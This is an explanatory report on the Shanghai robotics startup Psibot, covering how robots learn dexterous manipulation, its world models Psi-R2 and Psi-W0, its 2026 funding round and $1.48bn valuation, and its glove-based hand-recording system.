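# Psibot, its $1.48bn valuation and its world models for robots

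## Psibot and the basic ideas of robot learning

On 23 July 2026 Bloomberg reported that Psibot, a two-year-old robotics company in Shanghai, was close to raising nearly $100m at a valuation of $1.48bn. In late August TechNode's *Embodied-AI startup PsiBot raises over $100 million with industrial investors joining* (2026) reported that the company had completed the round. The Next Web's *China’s Psibot hits a $1.48bn valuation betting on ‘world models’* repeated Bloomberg's figures and the founder's forecast that embodied AI, AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot, would have its "GPT-2 moment" in two years. GPT-2 was the 2019 language model with which OpenAI showed that a program trained on internet text could write passable prose.

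Psibot, whose Chinese name is 灵初智能 (Lingchu Intelligence in many English reports), works on dexterous manipulation, which means handling objects with precise finger and hand movements, as in assembling a phone or folding a box. It develops models that control robot hands, gloves that record human hands at work, and a robot of its own.

### The company

Wang Qibin founded Psibot in 2024 and is its chief executive. Gasgoo's *2 Billion Yuan, Why Did State-Backed Capital Collectively Bet on This Robotics* credits him with more than two decades in the hardware business, including the presidency of the robotics arm of JD.com, the Chinese online retailer, and earlier jobs at BlackBerry and the speaker maker Sonos. The English reports of July 2026 call the founder Viktor Wang. This is almost certainly the same man, since the role matches and no other founder has that surname, but neither Gasgoo nor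 The Next Web connects the two names.

His co-founder Chen Yuanpei, born after 2000, is a protégé of the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and specialises in training robots by trial and error. The other co-founder, Chai Xiaojie, spent more than 15 years working on robotics and self-driving cars, with technical posts at Tencent, Alibaba and JD.com. Yang Yaodong, an assistant professor at Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, is chief scientist. The Next Web instead lists the founders as a Peking University dean, an Alibaba and Tencent veteran and a Stanford scholar. The last two descriptions fit Chai and Chen. The dean may be Yang, though Gasgoo gives Yang a more junior title and does not list him as a founder. Psibot and the university run a joint laboratory that works on the company's models and software tools, according to the World Robot Conference's exhibitor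 entry, *Shanghai PsiBot Intelligent Technology Co., Ltd*.

Psibot's early publicity relied on showpiece demonstrations. For the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, it prepared a robot that played mahjong against visitors for more than half an hour at a stretch, and another that picked up bags of takeaway food. The mahjong robot ran on a model called Psi R1, which had two parts. TechNode Global's *The Real VLA is Coming* describes them as a planner that works out the next step and a controller that turns it into movement. Wang Qibin told Wang Chulun (2025), in *WAIC 2025 preview*, that competitors abroad were still working on general grasping while Psibot led in long sequences of dexterous work, but he offered no measurements to support that ranking.

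By the spring of 2026 Psibot had shifted its emphasis to data. In March it announced 2 billion yuan of early funding and promoted Psi-SynEngine, its system for recording human hands. On 31 March it published a technical account of two new models, Psi-R2 and Psi-W0. Three weeks later it unveiled a robot, the ψ-SynRobot, and said mass production had begun.

Psibot calls its strategy "small full-stack". A full-stack robot maker would design and build everything, from the motors to the software. Hu explains in *PsiBot makes robots* that Psibot decides the hardware features that matter most to its models, such as the robot's structure, how far its joints can travel and how many degrees of freedom it has (independent ways of moving, like the bend of a single knuckle). Specialist suppliers then produce the core components and do the manufacturing. The robots have two arms, five-fingered hands and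 a wheeled base, so the company doesn't have to make them walk. Most of the research effort goes into models and software.

The arrangement is cheaper than building everything, and it lets Psibot control the parts that affect training. It also means much of what investors are paying for is data and models, which are harder for outsiders to inspect than a robot. Hu says Psibot also wants to supply models to other robot developers. It chose to start its own robots in warehouses and shops, reasoning that homes present too many unusual situations and that traditional factories don't share their data.

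### Teaching a robot to pick up an apple

Suppose a robot has to pick an apple off a table using the arm and hand that Psibot fitted to its 2025 delivery robot. The arm has seven degrees of freedom and the hand has six, so thirteen numbers describe any pose the robot can take, and moving means changing those numbers over time.

The model that chooses the changes is the *policy*. At each moment it receives an observation *o*, mainly the camera images, and an instruction *g*, such as "pick up the apple", and outputs an action *a*, the next movement of the joints. If π is the policy, then *a* = π(*o*, *g*). The robot moves, the cameras deliver a new image, and the policy chooses again, many times in the few seconds of a grasp. Engineers call this kind of policy a *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, because it turns images and a written instruction into movements.

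An observation is only a partial view of the scene. A camera shows the front of the apple, but not its weight, how slippery its skin is, or whether it has a soft spot at the back. Roboticists use the term *state* for the complete description of the world, including every position, speed and physical property. No robot has access to all of it. Much of the difficulty of handling objects comes from properties that a camera cannot detect before the fingers make contact.

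One attempt to grasp the apple is recorded as a *trajectory*, the sequence of positions and movements from the first reach to the final lift. At thirty readings a second, a five-second grasp yields 150 rows of thirteen numbers, plus the video. A run of the policy from start to finish is called a *rollout*.

The policy needs examples to be useful, and the traditional way to get them is *teleoperation*, in which a person steers the robot remotely by hand while a computer records the movements. The operator might wear a glove whose joints drive the robot's joints, and Psibot showed such equipment in 2025. Training then adjusts the policy until its movements match the operator's in the same situations. The recordings are accurate for the robot that made them, but every hour of data requires one robot and one person, and the operator works slowly because they have to keep watching the robot's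 fingers.

Engineers usually train a policy in two stages. *Pre-training* mixes recordings of apples, bags, boxes and phones so that the policy learns what grasps have in common. *Post-training* then fits the policy to a particular robot or job, and it can be short if the pre-training is good. Psibot claims in its technical post, *From Human Skill to Robotic Mastery* (2026), that fewer than 100 trajectories from a real robot are enough to prepare Psi-R2 for a task such as assembling a smartphone.

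When a policy trained by copying drifts a centimetre from the demonstrated path, it reaches a position that no demonstration covered, and its next movement is likely to be worse. *Reinforcement learning* deals with this by trial and reward. The policy attempts the grasp, the system scores the result (for example, one point if the apple leaves the table and none if it does not), and training makes the movements that earned points more likely. The policy can then learn to recover from a poor start, which the demonstrations may never have shown. But it needs a great many attempts, many of which fail, and on a physical robot someone has to put the apple back after each one.

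Another way to get examples is to record people, who pick up apples quickly and well. The difficulty is the *embodiment gap*, the set of differences in shape, movement, force and appearance between a human hand and a robot hand. Software can convert the recorded positions of a person's joints into positions for the robot's joints, which is called *retargeting*. Psibot uses the example of an apple to explain that this is not enough, because the converted joint angles are usually slightly off. An error that looks trivial on a screen can make the robot lose its grasp on a round object, which rolls if a finger arrives early. Even a robot hand that follows exactly the right path may press too hard or too softly.

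Psibot addresses this problem by using the converted human movement as a starting point and correcting it for the robot with reinforcement learning. In its technical post, the company traces this approach to a paper its team published in 2024. Its entire later system is based on this approach.

### Why robots have no internet to learn from

Language models learned from text that people had written over decades for their own purposes, but people left no comparable record of joint angles and fingertip pressures. In ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), Martin Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example of picking up a coffee mug. This involves the geometry of the scene, the motion of the hand and the contact with the cup, which Hebert calls "much more complex than just predicting the next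 word".

Online video is a plentiful but incomplete substitute. A clip of someone taking an apple from a bowl shows where the fingers go, but not how hard they press or how much the apple weighs. Gasgoo notes that models trained on such material often recognise a task but fail to carry it out. Computer simulation records every number exactly and costs little to run, but programmers have to approximate the friction, the forces and the shifts in an object's centre of gravity.

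Selling a product doesn't automatically produce the data either. Psibot fairly contrasts robots with self-driving cars on this point. A car with cameras can record a human driver's steering on an ordinary commute, but almost nobody operates robot hands in daily life. The ψ-SynRobot is an attempt to collect data while the robot works. According to Gasgoo's *PsiBot Unveils In-House Developed ψ-SynRobot and Launches Mass Production*, it stores images, touch readings and movements from every task it completes. However, a robot must already be good enough to do a job before it can collect data this way.

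Psibot gets around the circle by recording human workers. It trained Psi-R2 on 95,472 hours of human recordings and 5,417 hours of robot data, a ratio of about eighteen to one. Hu points out that well-funded competitors already combine simulation, video of people and feedback from working robots, so any advantage would have to come from the quantity and precision of Psibot's recordings.

### Three things called "world models"

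Psibot describes its field as world models, a term that causes a lot of confusion. In World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), Fei-Fei Li, the company's founder and a Stanford professor, calls the term one of the most overloaded in AI. At least three kinds of product go by the name, and the example of an apple on a table is enough to show how they differ.

A *scene generator* makes a three-dimensional place that a person can explore. World Labs' Marble makes one from text, a picture, a video or a rough spatial sketch, with solid surfaces that ordinary physics software can use. If asked for a kitchen, Marble could supply the table and the apple. If a hand then pushes the apple, the physics software has to calculate where it rolls.

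An *action-conditioned world model* takes the current image and a robot's planned movements and returns a video predicting the outcome. For example, the video might show the robot's fingers lifting an apple if they close in one place, but sending it rolling off the table if they close two centimetres to the left. Yann LeCun, the former chief AI scientist of Meta, has this kind of model in mind when he speaks of an AI agent predicting the consequences of its own actions. Google's Genie 3, which generates a scene frame by frame while a user steers through it, is similar, but it responds to the user's controls instead of a robot's joint movements.

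A *world action model*, or WAM, is a policy that takes an image and an instruction and predicts the coming video and the robot's movements together. The same computation produces, for example, a picture of the successful grasp and the joint commands for it. An action-conditioned model takes the planned actions as input, so engineers can give it a bad plan and see what it would lead to. They can't directly test a plan this way with a WAM, because it generates its own.

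Psibot builds an action-conditioned world model, Psi-W0, and a world action model, Psi-R2. It has not presented a scene generator. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation*, a survey by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), proposes that a world model must predict change over time, describe the external scene, and be relevant to what happens when the robot intervenes. Both Psibot models meet this definition, at least on paper. An ordinary policy does not, because it chooses movements without modelling their results, and neither does a static 3D kitchen, because it doesn't predict change.

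World Labs sorts models by their output and calls those that output images "renderers". Li warns that renderers are built to produce plausible images and cannot be trusted to train a robot. Psibot trains robot policies with Psi-W0, which outputs video, so the warning may apply to it. World Labs' commercial interest in its own approach is a reason for some caution about the warning. But Wang and colleagues, who are university researchers, have a similar worry that a model can generate convincing video and still get wrong whether a finger is touching the object. Psi-W0 is useful for training only if its video gets such physical details right, including when an apple would slip.

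The idea behind world models goes back at least to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality. Around 1990, a program called Dyna applied a similar idea to reinforcement learning by learning a model of what its actions did and practising on it between real attempts. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber popularised the phrase "world model" in 2018 with policies that trained inside an imagined environment. PlaNet and Dreamer, which soon followed, learned from camera images. PlaNet used its predictions to plan, and Dreamer used them to improve a policy. These earlier models mostly predicted compressed summaries of a scene, which suit computers but are hard for people to check. Psibot instead starts with a large video generator already trained on other footage, so its predictions are videos that anyone can watch.

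Psibot trains Psi-R2, the model that moves the robot, on recordings of human hands and a smaller share of robot data. A second model, Psi-W0, takes a planned movement and predicts the video that would result, including failures, which Psi-R2 cannot depict because it was trained only on successes. The two models run in a loop. Psi-R2 generates a way to grasp the apple, Psi-W0 predicts the result, and reinforcement learning adjusts Psi-R2 accordingly. Psibot then adds the best of the resulting trajectories to the training data for both models.

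## The funding round and the $1.48bn valuation

Psibot has used investors' money to pay for recording workers and training models, which cost money long before they bring in much revenue. It announced new funding in March, April and August 2026.

### From the first 2bn yuan to the August closing

On 10 March Psibot said it had raised 2bn yuan in its angel and pre-A rounds, usually a start-up's first investments. It did not say how much each round raised or, as Hu notes, disclose a valuation.

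Much of the money came from the state. According to Gasgoo's *PsiBot Announces Completion of 2 Billion Yuan Financing*, the angel investors included China Development Bank Capital, an arm of a state policy bank, and a media fund linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. Xuhui Capital, which Shanghai's local government owns, led the pre-A round, and state funds from nearby Wuxi also took part, as did private funds. The private venture capital firms Hillhouse and BlueRun had invested earlier, around the time of Psibot's founding, according to Yang Liang (2026) in *灵初智能完成新一轮过亿美元融资，蓝思科技等参投*.

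In April, Internet Info Agency (2026) reported further investments from the state-owned SDIC Advanced Manufacturing Fund and from Jingxi Ruiling, a fund that Beijing's state capital platform set up with one of the city's districts. Neither that report nor Gasgoo's *Embodied AI tech firm PsiBot closes new funding round* gives an amount.

Bloomberg reported in July that the carmaker Chery was leading the next round and that Lens Technology, which supplies Apple and Tesla, was taking part. The Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah's *"بسي بوت" الصينية تنضم إلى الشركات المليارية في الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) calls the founder Viktor Wang and reports that he used to work at BlackBerry and JD.com. Wang Qibin also worked at both companies, which suggests that the two names refer to the same person.

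When the round closed at more than $100m, TechNode listed these investors:

- Ningbo Tuopu Group, a maker of car parts and robot components
- a fund that Chery's parent company backs
- Lens Technology
- 37 Interactive Entertainment, a video-game company
- Wuhu Investment Holding Group, from the city where Chery has its headquarters
- Fosun Fortune Capital, an investment firm
- Zhuhai Technology Industry Group, which already held shares and bought more

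The July reports had Chery Automobile itself leading. The August ones mention only the fund and don't say who led.

Reports of the amount raised also differ. ChinaVenture's *独家｜千亿首富出手，王启斌又融数亿美元* (2026), which includes an interview with Wang, gives it as "several hundred million dollars", while Psibot says "more than $100m". Psibot's figure is safer, since a company has little reason to understate what it has raised.

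None of these closing reports repeats the $1.48bn. ChinaVenture comes closest, writing that Psibot has joined the "10-billion-yuan unicorns" among companies that build robot brains. (A unicorn is a private company worth more than $1bn, though the Chinese press often uses a threshold of 10bn yuan.) In June, Caixin Global's *Chinese startup Manifold AI raises fresh funding* (2026) converted 1bn yuan to $148m. At that rate $1.48bn is almost exactly 10bn yuan, so Psibot and its investors probably agreed on a round number in yuan, which Bloomberg converted to dollars. This inference would make the July and August reports consistent.

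Still, terms can change before a deal closes. In October, TechNode's *Robot maker AGIBOT nears new funding round at RMB 50 billion valuation* (2026) reported that AgiBot, a Shanghai maker of humanoid robots, was about to raise between 1bn and 1.5bn yuan. By early December, AgiBot had raised several billion yuan at a valuation above 60bn, according to TechNode's *AgiBot reportedly raises billions of yuan at valuation above $9 billion* (2026). Psibot's $1.48bn valuation is also a pre-closing figure, and no published report confirms it as final.

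### How $100m turns into $1.48bn

Investors paid about $100m for a small part of Psibot. The $1.48bn valuation is what the whole company would be worth if every share were worth the price they paid per share.

Suppose Psibot had 138 million shares before the round and agreed to sell new ones at $10 each. The existing shares would then be worth $1.38bn, which investors call the *pre-money* valuation. The new investors put in $100m and receive 10 million new shares. The company now has 148 million shares and another $100m in the bank, so its *post-money* valuation is $1.48bn. In general,

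post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new money

new investors' stake = new money ÷ post-money valuation

In this example the stake is 100 ÷ 1,480, or about 6.8%. If $1.48bn is instead the pre-money figure, the post-money valuation is $1.58bn and the same $100m buys about 6.3%. The reports on Psibot don't specify which it is. The distinction hardly matters for a round this small, but it can make a large difference when the new money is large relative to the company. Yann LeCun's start-up AMI raised $1.03bn in March at a valuation of $3.5bn, "not including dollars raised", according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). The new investors therefore got about 23% of AMI, whereas treating $3.5bn as the post-money figure would give 29%.

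The amount raised matters more in Psibot's case. If Psibot raised $300m, which would fit ChinaVenture's figure of several hundred million dollars, the new investors would own about a fifth of the company at a post-money valuation of $1.48bn.

The valuation is based on a share price that Psibot negotiates with a handful of investors, who are guessing what the company might be worth in five or ten years. Revenue doesn't enter the calculation. An investor who saw a one-in-ten chance of Psibot becoming a $20bn company, and otherwise expected it to be worth nothing, could justify a valuation of $2bn before allowing for the wait. At one chance in twenty, the figure would be $1bn. Nobody can estimate such odds to within a factor of two for a company founded in 2024, so the third digit in "$1.48bn" carries no information about the business.

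This kind of calculation may also overstate a company's value. The most optimistic investors buy the shares, while those who find the price absurd stay away. On a stock exchange, they could bet against the company. New investors in private companies also tend to get better terms than the founders and staff, often including a right to take their money out first if someone buys the company. If Psibot were later sold for $500m, a plain 6.8% stake would bring in $34m, but an investor with that right could recover the full $100m. Shares with this protection are worth more than ordinary ones, but the headline valuation is calculated as if every share had it. Psibot's terms are private, so the size of the effect here is unknown.

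### The reported total of "about $300m"

The July reports also said that Psibot had raised about $300m since its founding, which is hard to reconcile with the company's own announcements. The 2bn yuan from March is worth about $295m at mid-2026 exchange rates (Hu, writing in March, converted it to $280m). Another $100m should bring the total to between $380m and $395m, plus whatever Psibot raised in April.

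The simplest explanation is that the $300m is the March figure converted to dollars and excludes the new round. This is also an inference, and the wording of the reports counts against it. Al-Eqtisadiah writes that the new round brings the total to about $300m, and The Next Web writes that Psibot "has now raised" that much. If they are right, Psibot had raised only about $200m (about 1.35bn yuan) before the summer, roughly two-thirds of the March figure.

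A gap of that size could arise if the March total included money that investors had promised but not yet paid, which is common when a fund releases an investment in stages. It could also be a journalist's mistake. Without accounts from Psibot, there is no way to tell whether either explanation is right, only that the company has announced rounds worth at least $380m while the press credits it with about $300m.

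### What the investors may want

The stated reasons for the August round come mostly from Psibot. Wang told ChinaVenture that the company had searched Chinese industry for the shareholders it most wanted, and had settled on cars, consumer electronics and optical equipment as the three fields where China has a clear advantage. Tuopu and Lens know how to manufacture in volume to a carmaker's standards, and both can now build Psibot's products under contract and help develop them for mass production. In return, Lens will open some of its work sites to Psibot's robots this year, and Tuopu is preparing other sites with Psibot.

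Because of these arrangements, Lens and Tuopu may have been willing to pay more than a purely financial investor, who can profit only if the shares rise. They could also earn money by manufacturing the robots, and they might learn early whether such robots can replace labour on their own production lines. That is a guess about their motives, though ChinaVenture similarly describes the three manufacturers in the round as both potential customers and owners of the sites where robots might work. It adds that Lens has a robot business of its own and has backed more than one company in the field, so its investment is not a strong sign that it expects Psibot to win.

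According to Wang, Psibot's earlier shareholders also include Zhongji Innolight, which makes optical components for data centres, and YOFC, which makes fibre-optic cable. Al-Eqtisadiah reports that Psibot tests its systems at one of the world's largest makers of fibre-optic cable, but does not name the company. YOFC fits the description. If it is the company, one of Psibot's few known test sites belongs to a shareholder, and a trial there is weaker evidence of demand than a trial at a company that has not invested in Psibot.

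Wang also gave a less flattering reason for turning to industrial investors. When ChinaVenture asked whether ordinary financial investors could no longer keep up, he said some were under pressure this year. One such investor, Fosun's investment arm, still took part in the August round, but the manufacturers were the main investors.

The state investors' published aims are broad. Internet Info Agency describes the SDIC fund as focused on "hard-tech and strategic emerging industries" and Jingxi Ruiling as concentrating on AI and intelligent manufacturing. Commentators have suggested more specific reasons for the investment. Hu notes that Psibot announced its 2bn yuan during the Two Sessions, the annual political meetings in Beijing, which this year unveiled a five-year plan with fresh emphasis on AI and robotics. Hu thinks the investment fits a wider effort to move AI from the laboratory into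 the economy. Gasgoo thinks Psibot attracted the investors by promising to build China's largest collection of hand-movement data.

Wang's more mundane explanation is that the mix of investors in the sector changed after the state named embodied AI as one of six industries of the future. Funds from Shanghai, Wuxi, Beijing, Wuhu and Zhuhai now hold shares in Psibot. Chinese local governments often use such investments to attract employers, though nothing published shows that Psibot promised to bring jobs in return. Still, a public fund with a policy to carry out has reasons to invest that are unrelated to whether 10bn yuan is a good price.

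### Psibot's price beside its competitors'

China has many embodied AI unicorns, although the Saudi report calls Psibot one of the few in embodied AI and world models. Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion* (2026) counted 22 embodied AI companies there worth more than 10bn yuan by mid-July. Nineteen had passed that mark since January, and four of the 22 had passed 20bn. Robotera, a Beijing robot maker, has almost exactly the same valuation as Psibot. ROBOTERA (2026) announced in March that a 1bn yuan round had taken its valuation past 10bn yuan.

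Two Shenzhen companies reached nearly twice Psibot's $1.48bn valuation on the same day in June. X Square Robot (2026) put its valuation at more than 20bn yuan, or $2.8bn, and *Chinese robotics outfits AI2 Robotics and X Square Robots each secure funding* (Dotson, 2026) gave the same dollar figure for AI² Robotics. AI² raised nearly $735m, about half of what Psibot was supposedly worth a month later.

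American companies have higher valuations at a similar or earlier commercial stage. Generalist AI, which also develops general-purpose models for robots, raised $400m at a $2bn valuation (Dotson, 2026, *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence*). Physical Intelligence of San Francisco, perhaps the best-known company in the field, had no revenue yet when it was in talks in October to raise at least $1bn at a valuation of about $20bn (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*).

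The last column below assumes that each valuation includes the new money.

| Company | Valuation | New money | Date in 2026 | Share of company sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence (US) | about $20bn | at least $1bn | October, in talks | about 5% or more |
| AgiBot (China) | over 60bn yuan (about $9bn) | several billion yuan | December | unclear |
| AI² Robotics (China) | about $2.8bn | nearly $735m | June | about 26% |
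| X Square Robot (China) | over $2.8bn | undisclosed | June | unclear |
| Generalist AI (US) | $2bn | $400m | June | 20% |
| Psibot (China) | $1.48bn, unconfirmed at closing | over $100m | August | about 7% |
| Robotera (China) | over 10bn yuan | 1bn yuan | March | up to 10% |

Psibot sold a smaller share of itself than most of these companies did, so its valuation is based on a smaller investment. AI²'s investors put in seven times as much money as Psibot's.

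AgiBot is the only company in the table for which the reports give sales. Its revenue was 1.05bn yuan in 2025 and about 2bn in the first half of 2026. Investors are paying about 57 times its 2025 revenue, or 15 times its current annual rate if the second half matches the first. That is expensive, but the same ratio can't be calculated for Psibot because the reports of its funding give no revenue figure. To justify a valuation of 10bn yuan at 15 times sales, Psibot would need to sell nearly 670m yuan (about $99m) a year. Its known work with customers consists of trials and small deployments.

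### Is it a bubble?

Psibot raised its money during a boom in Chinese embodied AI. Companies in the field took in 93.5bn yuan ($13.8bn) in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the data provider ITJuzi reported by Yicai. That was five times as much as a year earlier, and the number of deals more than doubled to 322. Hu cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that global sales of humanoid robots were $440m in 2025. Half a year's investment in China was therefore more than thirty times a full year's global sales, and Psibot's $1.48bn valuation alone was more than three times those sales. The comparison is a little unfair, because embodied AI also includes robots that don't look human and the models that run robots, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

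The investors' case is that sales are growing so fast that last year's figures no longer matter. IDC counted about 18,000 humanoids shipped in 2025, six times as many as in 2024, at an average price of roughly $24,000. AgiBot's revenue for the first half of 2026 was about $295m, two-thirds of IDC's figure for all humanoid sales in 2025, although AgiBot also sells components and data.

Investors can also see a way to get their money back, through a Hong Kong listing. Ten robotics companies listed there in the first half of the year, and another 16 had applied. Venture funds also don't need every company to succeed, because one big success could cover the losses on the others. Hillhouse's early-stage arm, one of Psibot's first backers, took part in 18 rounds at 14 embodied AI companies in those six months.

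Liu Yinghang, a partner at the advisory firm Scale Partners, told Yicai that robots which only appear in demonstrations, marketing and research have short-term commercial value, and that "as valuations continue to rise, the bubble will only get bigger". Yicai's other industry sources said large-scale use was still some way off. They expected a shakeout to begin once one company found a working business model, presumably because customers and investors would then leave the rest.

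The growth in sales is also less reassuring given who is buying. Hu notes that demand still comes largely from entertainment, education and research, and data collection. Robots bought to collect data are a cost of developing other robots, and investment probably pays for many of them. If that funding stopped, so would some of the sales that now seem to justify it.

Wang has every reason to promote the market, but his view is surprisingly close to that of the sceptics. He described the first half's fundraising to ChinaVenture as "crazy" and blamed it on the state's endorsement of the sector and the arrival of world models as a new story, which gave venture funds that had invested last year a reason to invest again. Psibot has plainly benefited from both. He said that no company's models were decisively ahead yet, and that about five companies in China were seriously trying, including his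 own. Placing Psibot in the top five is self-serving, but a founder gains nothing by admitting that nobody leads, and investors who are paying for a technical lead should take that admission seriously.

He does claim a head start in the systems for collecting and processing data. Newer competitors may have excellent algorithms, he argues, but they will need time to build the engineering around them. This is the strongest part of Psibot's case, and the company intends to spend much of the August money on it, with a target of a million hours of human recordings by the end of the year. Hu suggests that other robot developers could provide a steady income by paying to use Psibot's data and training systems. But when ChinaVenture asked whether the leading developers would buy data from Psibot, Wang replied that they were all building the capacity themselves. On that evidence, Psibot will have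 to recover the cost of the recordings through better robots and models rather than by selling data to competitors.

Wang said some companies may fall behind in the first half of 2027, and some will be in danger. He doubts that a stock-market listing will save the weak ones, because he expects share prices to diverge once investors can compare companies individually, as happened with self-driving cars. Psibot has more than $100m in new funding, but it has not said how fast it is spending, so it is unclear how long the money will last.

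## Recording human hands with gloves and cameras

Psibot plans to spend much of its new money on Psi-SynEngine, the hand-recording system it released in December 2025. The product manual by PsiBot (2026) lists three parts: a portable glove kit, software that processes recordings from ordinary workplaces, and a model that converts human movements for robots. Some people wear the glove while they work. Others work with bare hands while a camera films from their point of view, and software estimates their movements from the video.

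### The glove

A worker on a phone assembly line could wear an exoskeleton glove while pressing a back cover into place. The glove's jointed frame bends with the fingers, so its sensors can measure angles that a camera might not see. According to Gasgoo's *Why Did State-Backed Capital Collectively Bet on This Robotics Startup?*, Psibot's version records every degree of freedom of the hand and arm, along with touch, without interfering with the job.

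The arm matters because finger angles alone describe a pinch without showing where it happened. Touch data helps because video often can't distinguish a fingertip pressing on the cover from one hovering just above it. Psibot's glove senses contact across the whole hand through its fabric. In *From Human Skill to Robotic Mastery*, the company says collecting touch data from people costs less than a tenth as much as collecting it from robots, whose touch sensors are often unreliable and produce incompatible data. It also argues that contact is what human and robot hands have in common, since both have to press on the cover even though their joints differ.

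Before a recording session, Psibot calibrates the glove by having an operator steer a robot with it. If the operator's thumb and forefinger meet but the robot's stop a few millimetres apart, engineers can adjust how hand movements are converted into robot movements until both pairs meet. After the session, software corrects drift in the tracked position. The aim is a trajectory precise enough to replay on a real robot. In its July 2025 catalogue, PsiBot (2025) listed a steering glove and a recording device as separate products, while the 2026 manual lists a glove for both jobs.

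A calibration can become inaccurate once the hand is holding something, because fingers and joints give slightly under load. In *SEED-UMI* (2026), Yu, Wu and colleagues trained robot policies on recordings from their own exoskeleton. The policies succeeded 57% of the time when the researchers calibrated the device only in free air, and 70% when they also included grasps of real objects. Psibot does not say in its technical post whether its operators handle objects while calibrating.

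### Working from video alone

Without a glove, software has to infer everything about the hands from the picture. Psibot trained a model that detects whether the left and right hands are in view, using neighbouring frames as well as the current one, and fits a digital hand to each. The digital hand is MANO, a standard computer-vision model that produces a complete three-dimensional hand from a few dozen numbers describing its shape and joint angles.

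This places the hand relative to the camera, which moves with the worker's head. If the worker turns ten degrees to the right, a hand resting on the bench half a metre away seems to slide almost 9 cm to the left. To remove this false movement, the software needs the camera's orientation *R* and position *c* at every moment. A point on the hand then has the room position

*p*(room) = *R* · *p*(camera) + *c*

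Psibot combines two existing programs to estimate the camera's movement and the depth of the scene. DPVO follows small patches of the image from frame to frame to work out how the camera moved. Any4D estimates how far away things are, which a single camera can't measure directly because a small object nearby can look the same as a large one farther off. Pei (2026) notes in a survey of the field, *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, that hand positions estimated from one camera tend to drift, so researchers usually need a correction of this kind.

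Hands also leave the picture, and Psibot fills brief gaps with a smooth curve between the hand's last position before the gap and its first one after. It rejected the gap-filling component of HaWoR, an earlier system for reconstructing hands from first-person video, because its errors were too large. A smooth curve is a reasonable guess for a hand that disappears for a fifth of a second on its way to a screw, but it would be wrong if the worker picked up a second screw out of view.

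Software then labels the recordings and checks their quality, and people review them only at the end. Psi-W0, the company's video-predicting model, contributes a quality score, but Psibot trained it on its own recordings, so the score may be too high when a recording contains errors common in that data. Pei also cites research showing that filters that catch bad recordings don't necessarily lead to better policies, and concludes that the real test is how the robot performs.

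### How accurate are the recordings?

Psibot claims errors of less than a millimetre for its glove and a few millimetres for its video software. In April, however, Gasgoo wrote in a report on Psibot's own announcement that vision alone typically produces errors of centimetres. Both could be true if Psibot's software is far more accurate than most, or if the millimetre figure refers to the fingers' positions relative to the wrist and the centimetre figure to the hand's position in the room. Psibot has not explained what it measured or how.

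Small errors in angle or timing can misplace a recorded hand by several millimetres. An error of one degree in the camera's orientation misplaces a hand half a metre away by about 9 mm. With a glove, an error of one degree at the base of a 9 cm finger moves the fingertip by 1.6 mm, and one degree at the elbow moves it by about 8 mm. If a hand is moving at a metre a second, a glove reading that is five milliseconds out of step with the video is 5 mm out of place. In work on timing, *T-800* (2026) presents a glove that takes 800 synchronised readings a second from 18 motion sensors.

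Among the research devices in Pei's survey, one hand exoskeleton has joint errors of just under a degree, and a system built around an arm exoskeleton has an error of 1.7 mm. Sub-millimetre accuracy for the whole hand and arm would therefore be impressive. It is more plausible for fingertips relative to the palm, or under ideal conditions.

To test the claim, Psibot could have people with different hand sizes wear the glove while a laboratory motion-capture system tracks reflective markers on their fingers. The test should measure the average and worst fingertip errors in room coordinates, during contact with real objects and after several hours of wear. Engineers could also replay uncorrected glove recordings on a robot and count the successes. In Psibot's internal comparison, glove recordings converted to robot movements better than recordings from other devices, but the company used Psi-W0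 to generate the movements and published no figures.

Psibot thinks its most accurate recordings could eventually replace robot data in post-training, and that less accurate ones are suitable only for pre-training, where quantity makes up for some of the error. It found that very noisy recordings made its models worse.

### Why record workers instead of steering robots?

Wang Qibin says that recording with gloves costs about a tenth as much as teleoperation. Pei collected industry estimates for China of 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour for teleoperation and 100 to 200 yuan for first-person video, which suggests that video costs a fifth as much. Neither figure comes with a detailed breakdown, but a large saving is plausible because nobody has to buy, run or repair a robot to make a recording.

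Psibot also wants to avoid hiring people just to make recordings. It proposes that assembly workers and supermarket cashiers wear the gloves during their normal shifts, which their employers already pay for. The claimed one-tenth cost may therefore depend on how much extra, if anything, workers receive for wearing the gloves. Psibot is also planning a portable version for crowdsourced recording, which it expects to be cheaper still.

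Its other argument is about speed. Factories plan around *takt time*, the time allowed for each unit on a production line. If a line has to turn out 1,920 phones in an eight-hour shift, the takt time is 15 seconds. A robot that needs 18 seconds for its step will slow the whole line, even if it does the step well.

Psibot illustrates the slowness of teleoperation with an arm that can move at 1,200 units, of which a remote operator reaches only 800 or less. A worker doing a familiar job could record at the full 1,200. A motion that takes 18 seconds by teleoperation would then take

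18 × 800 ÷ 1,200 = 12 seconds

which is fast enough for the line. The 800 and 1,200 are hypothetical numbers, though, and only the moving part of a task gets faster. If six of the 18 seconds go on waiting for an electric screwdriver, the total falls to 14 seconds, which only just meets the target.

Independent measurements suggest that Psibot's illustration is, if anything, modest. In *DEXPORT* (Xie, Fu and colleagues, 2026), an expert repeated a pick-and-place task for half an hour with each of several methods. The expert made 275 recordings with bare hands, 3.2 times the 86 made by steering a robot with a glove. The result supports Psibot's basic point, although it counts finished recordings rather than arm speed, and a worker in an exoskeleton glove would probably be slower than one with bare hands.

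### Other ways to capture a hand

Xie and colleagues nevertheless regard bare-hand recordings as incomplete. When a robot grips a package, its controller commands the fingers to close further than the package allows, which makes them squeeze it. A recording of a human hand shows where the fingers stopped, but contains no such command. Their device, DexPort, instead mounts the robot's own hand on a handle. The operator carries it to the object and moves the fingers with buttons and a joystick, while the device records both the commands and the positions.

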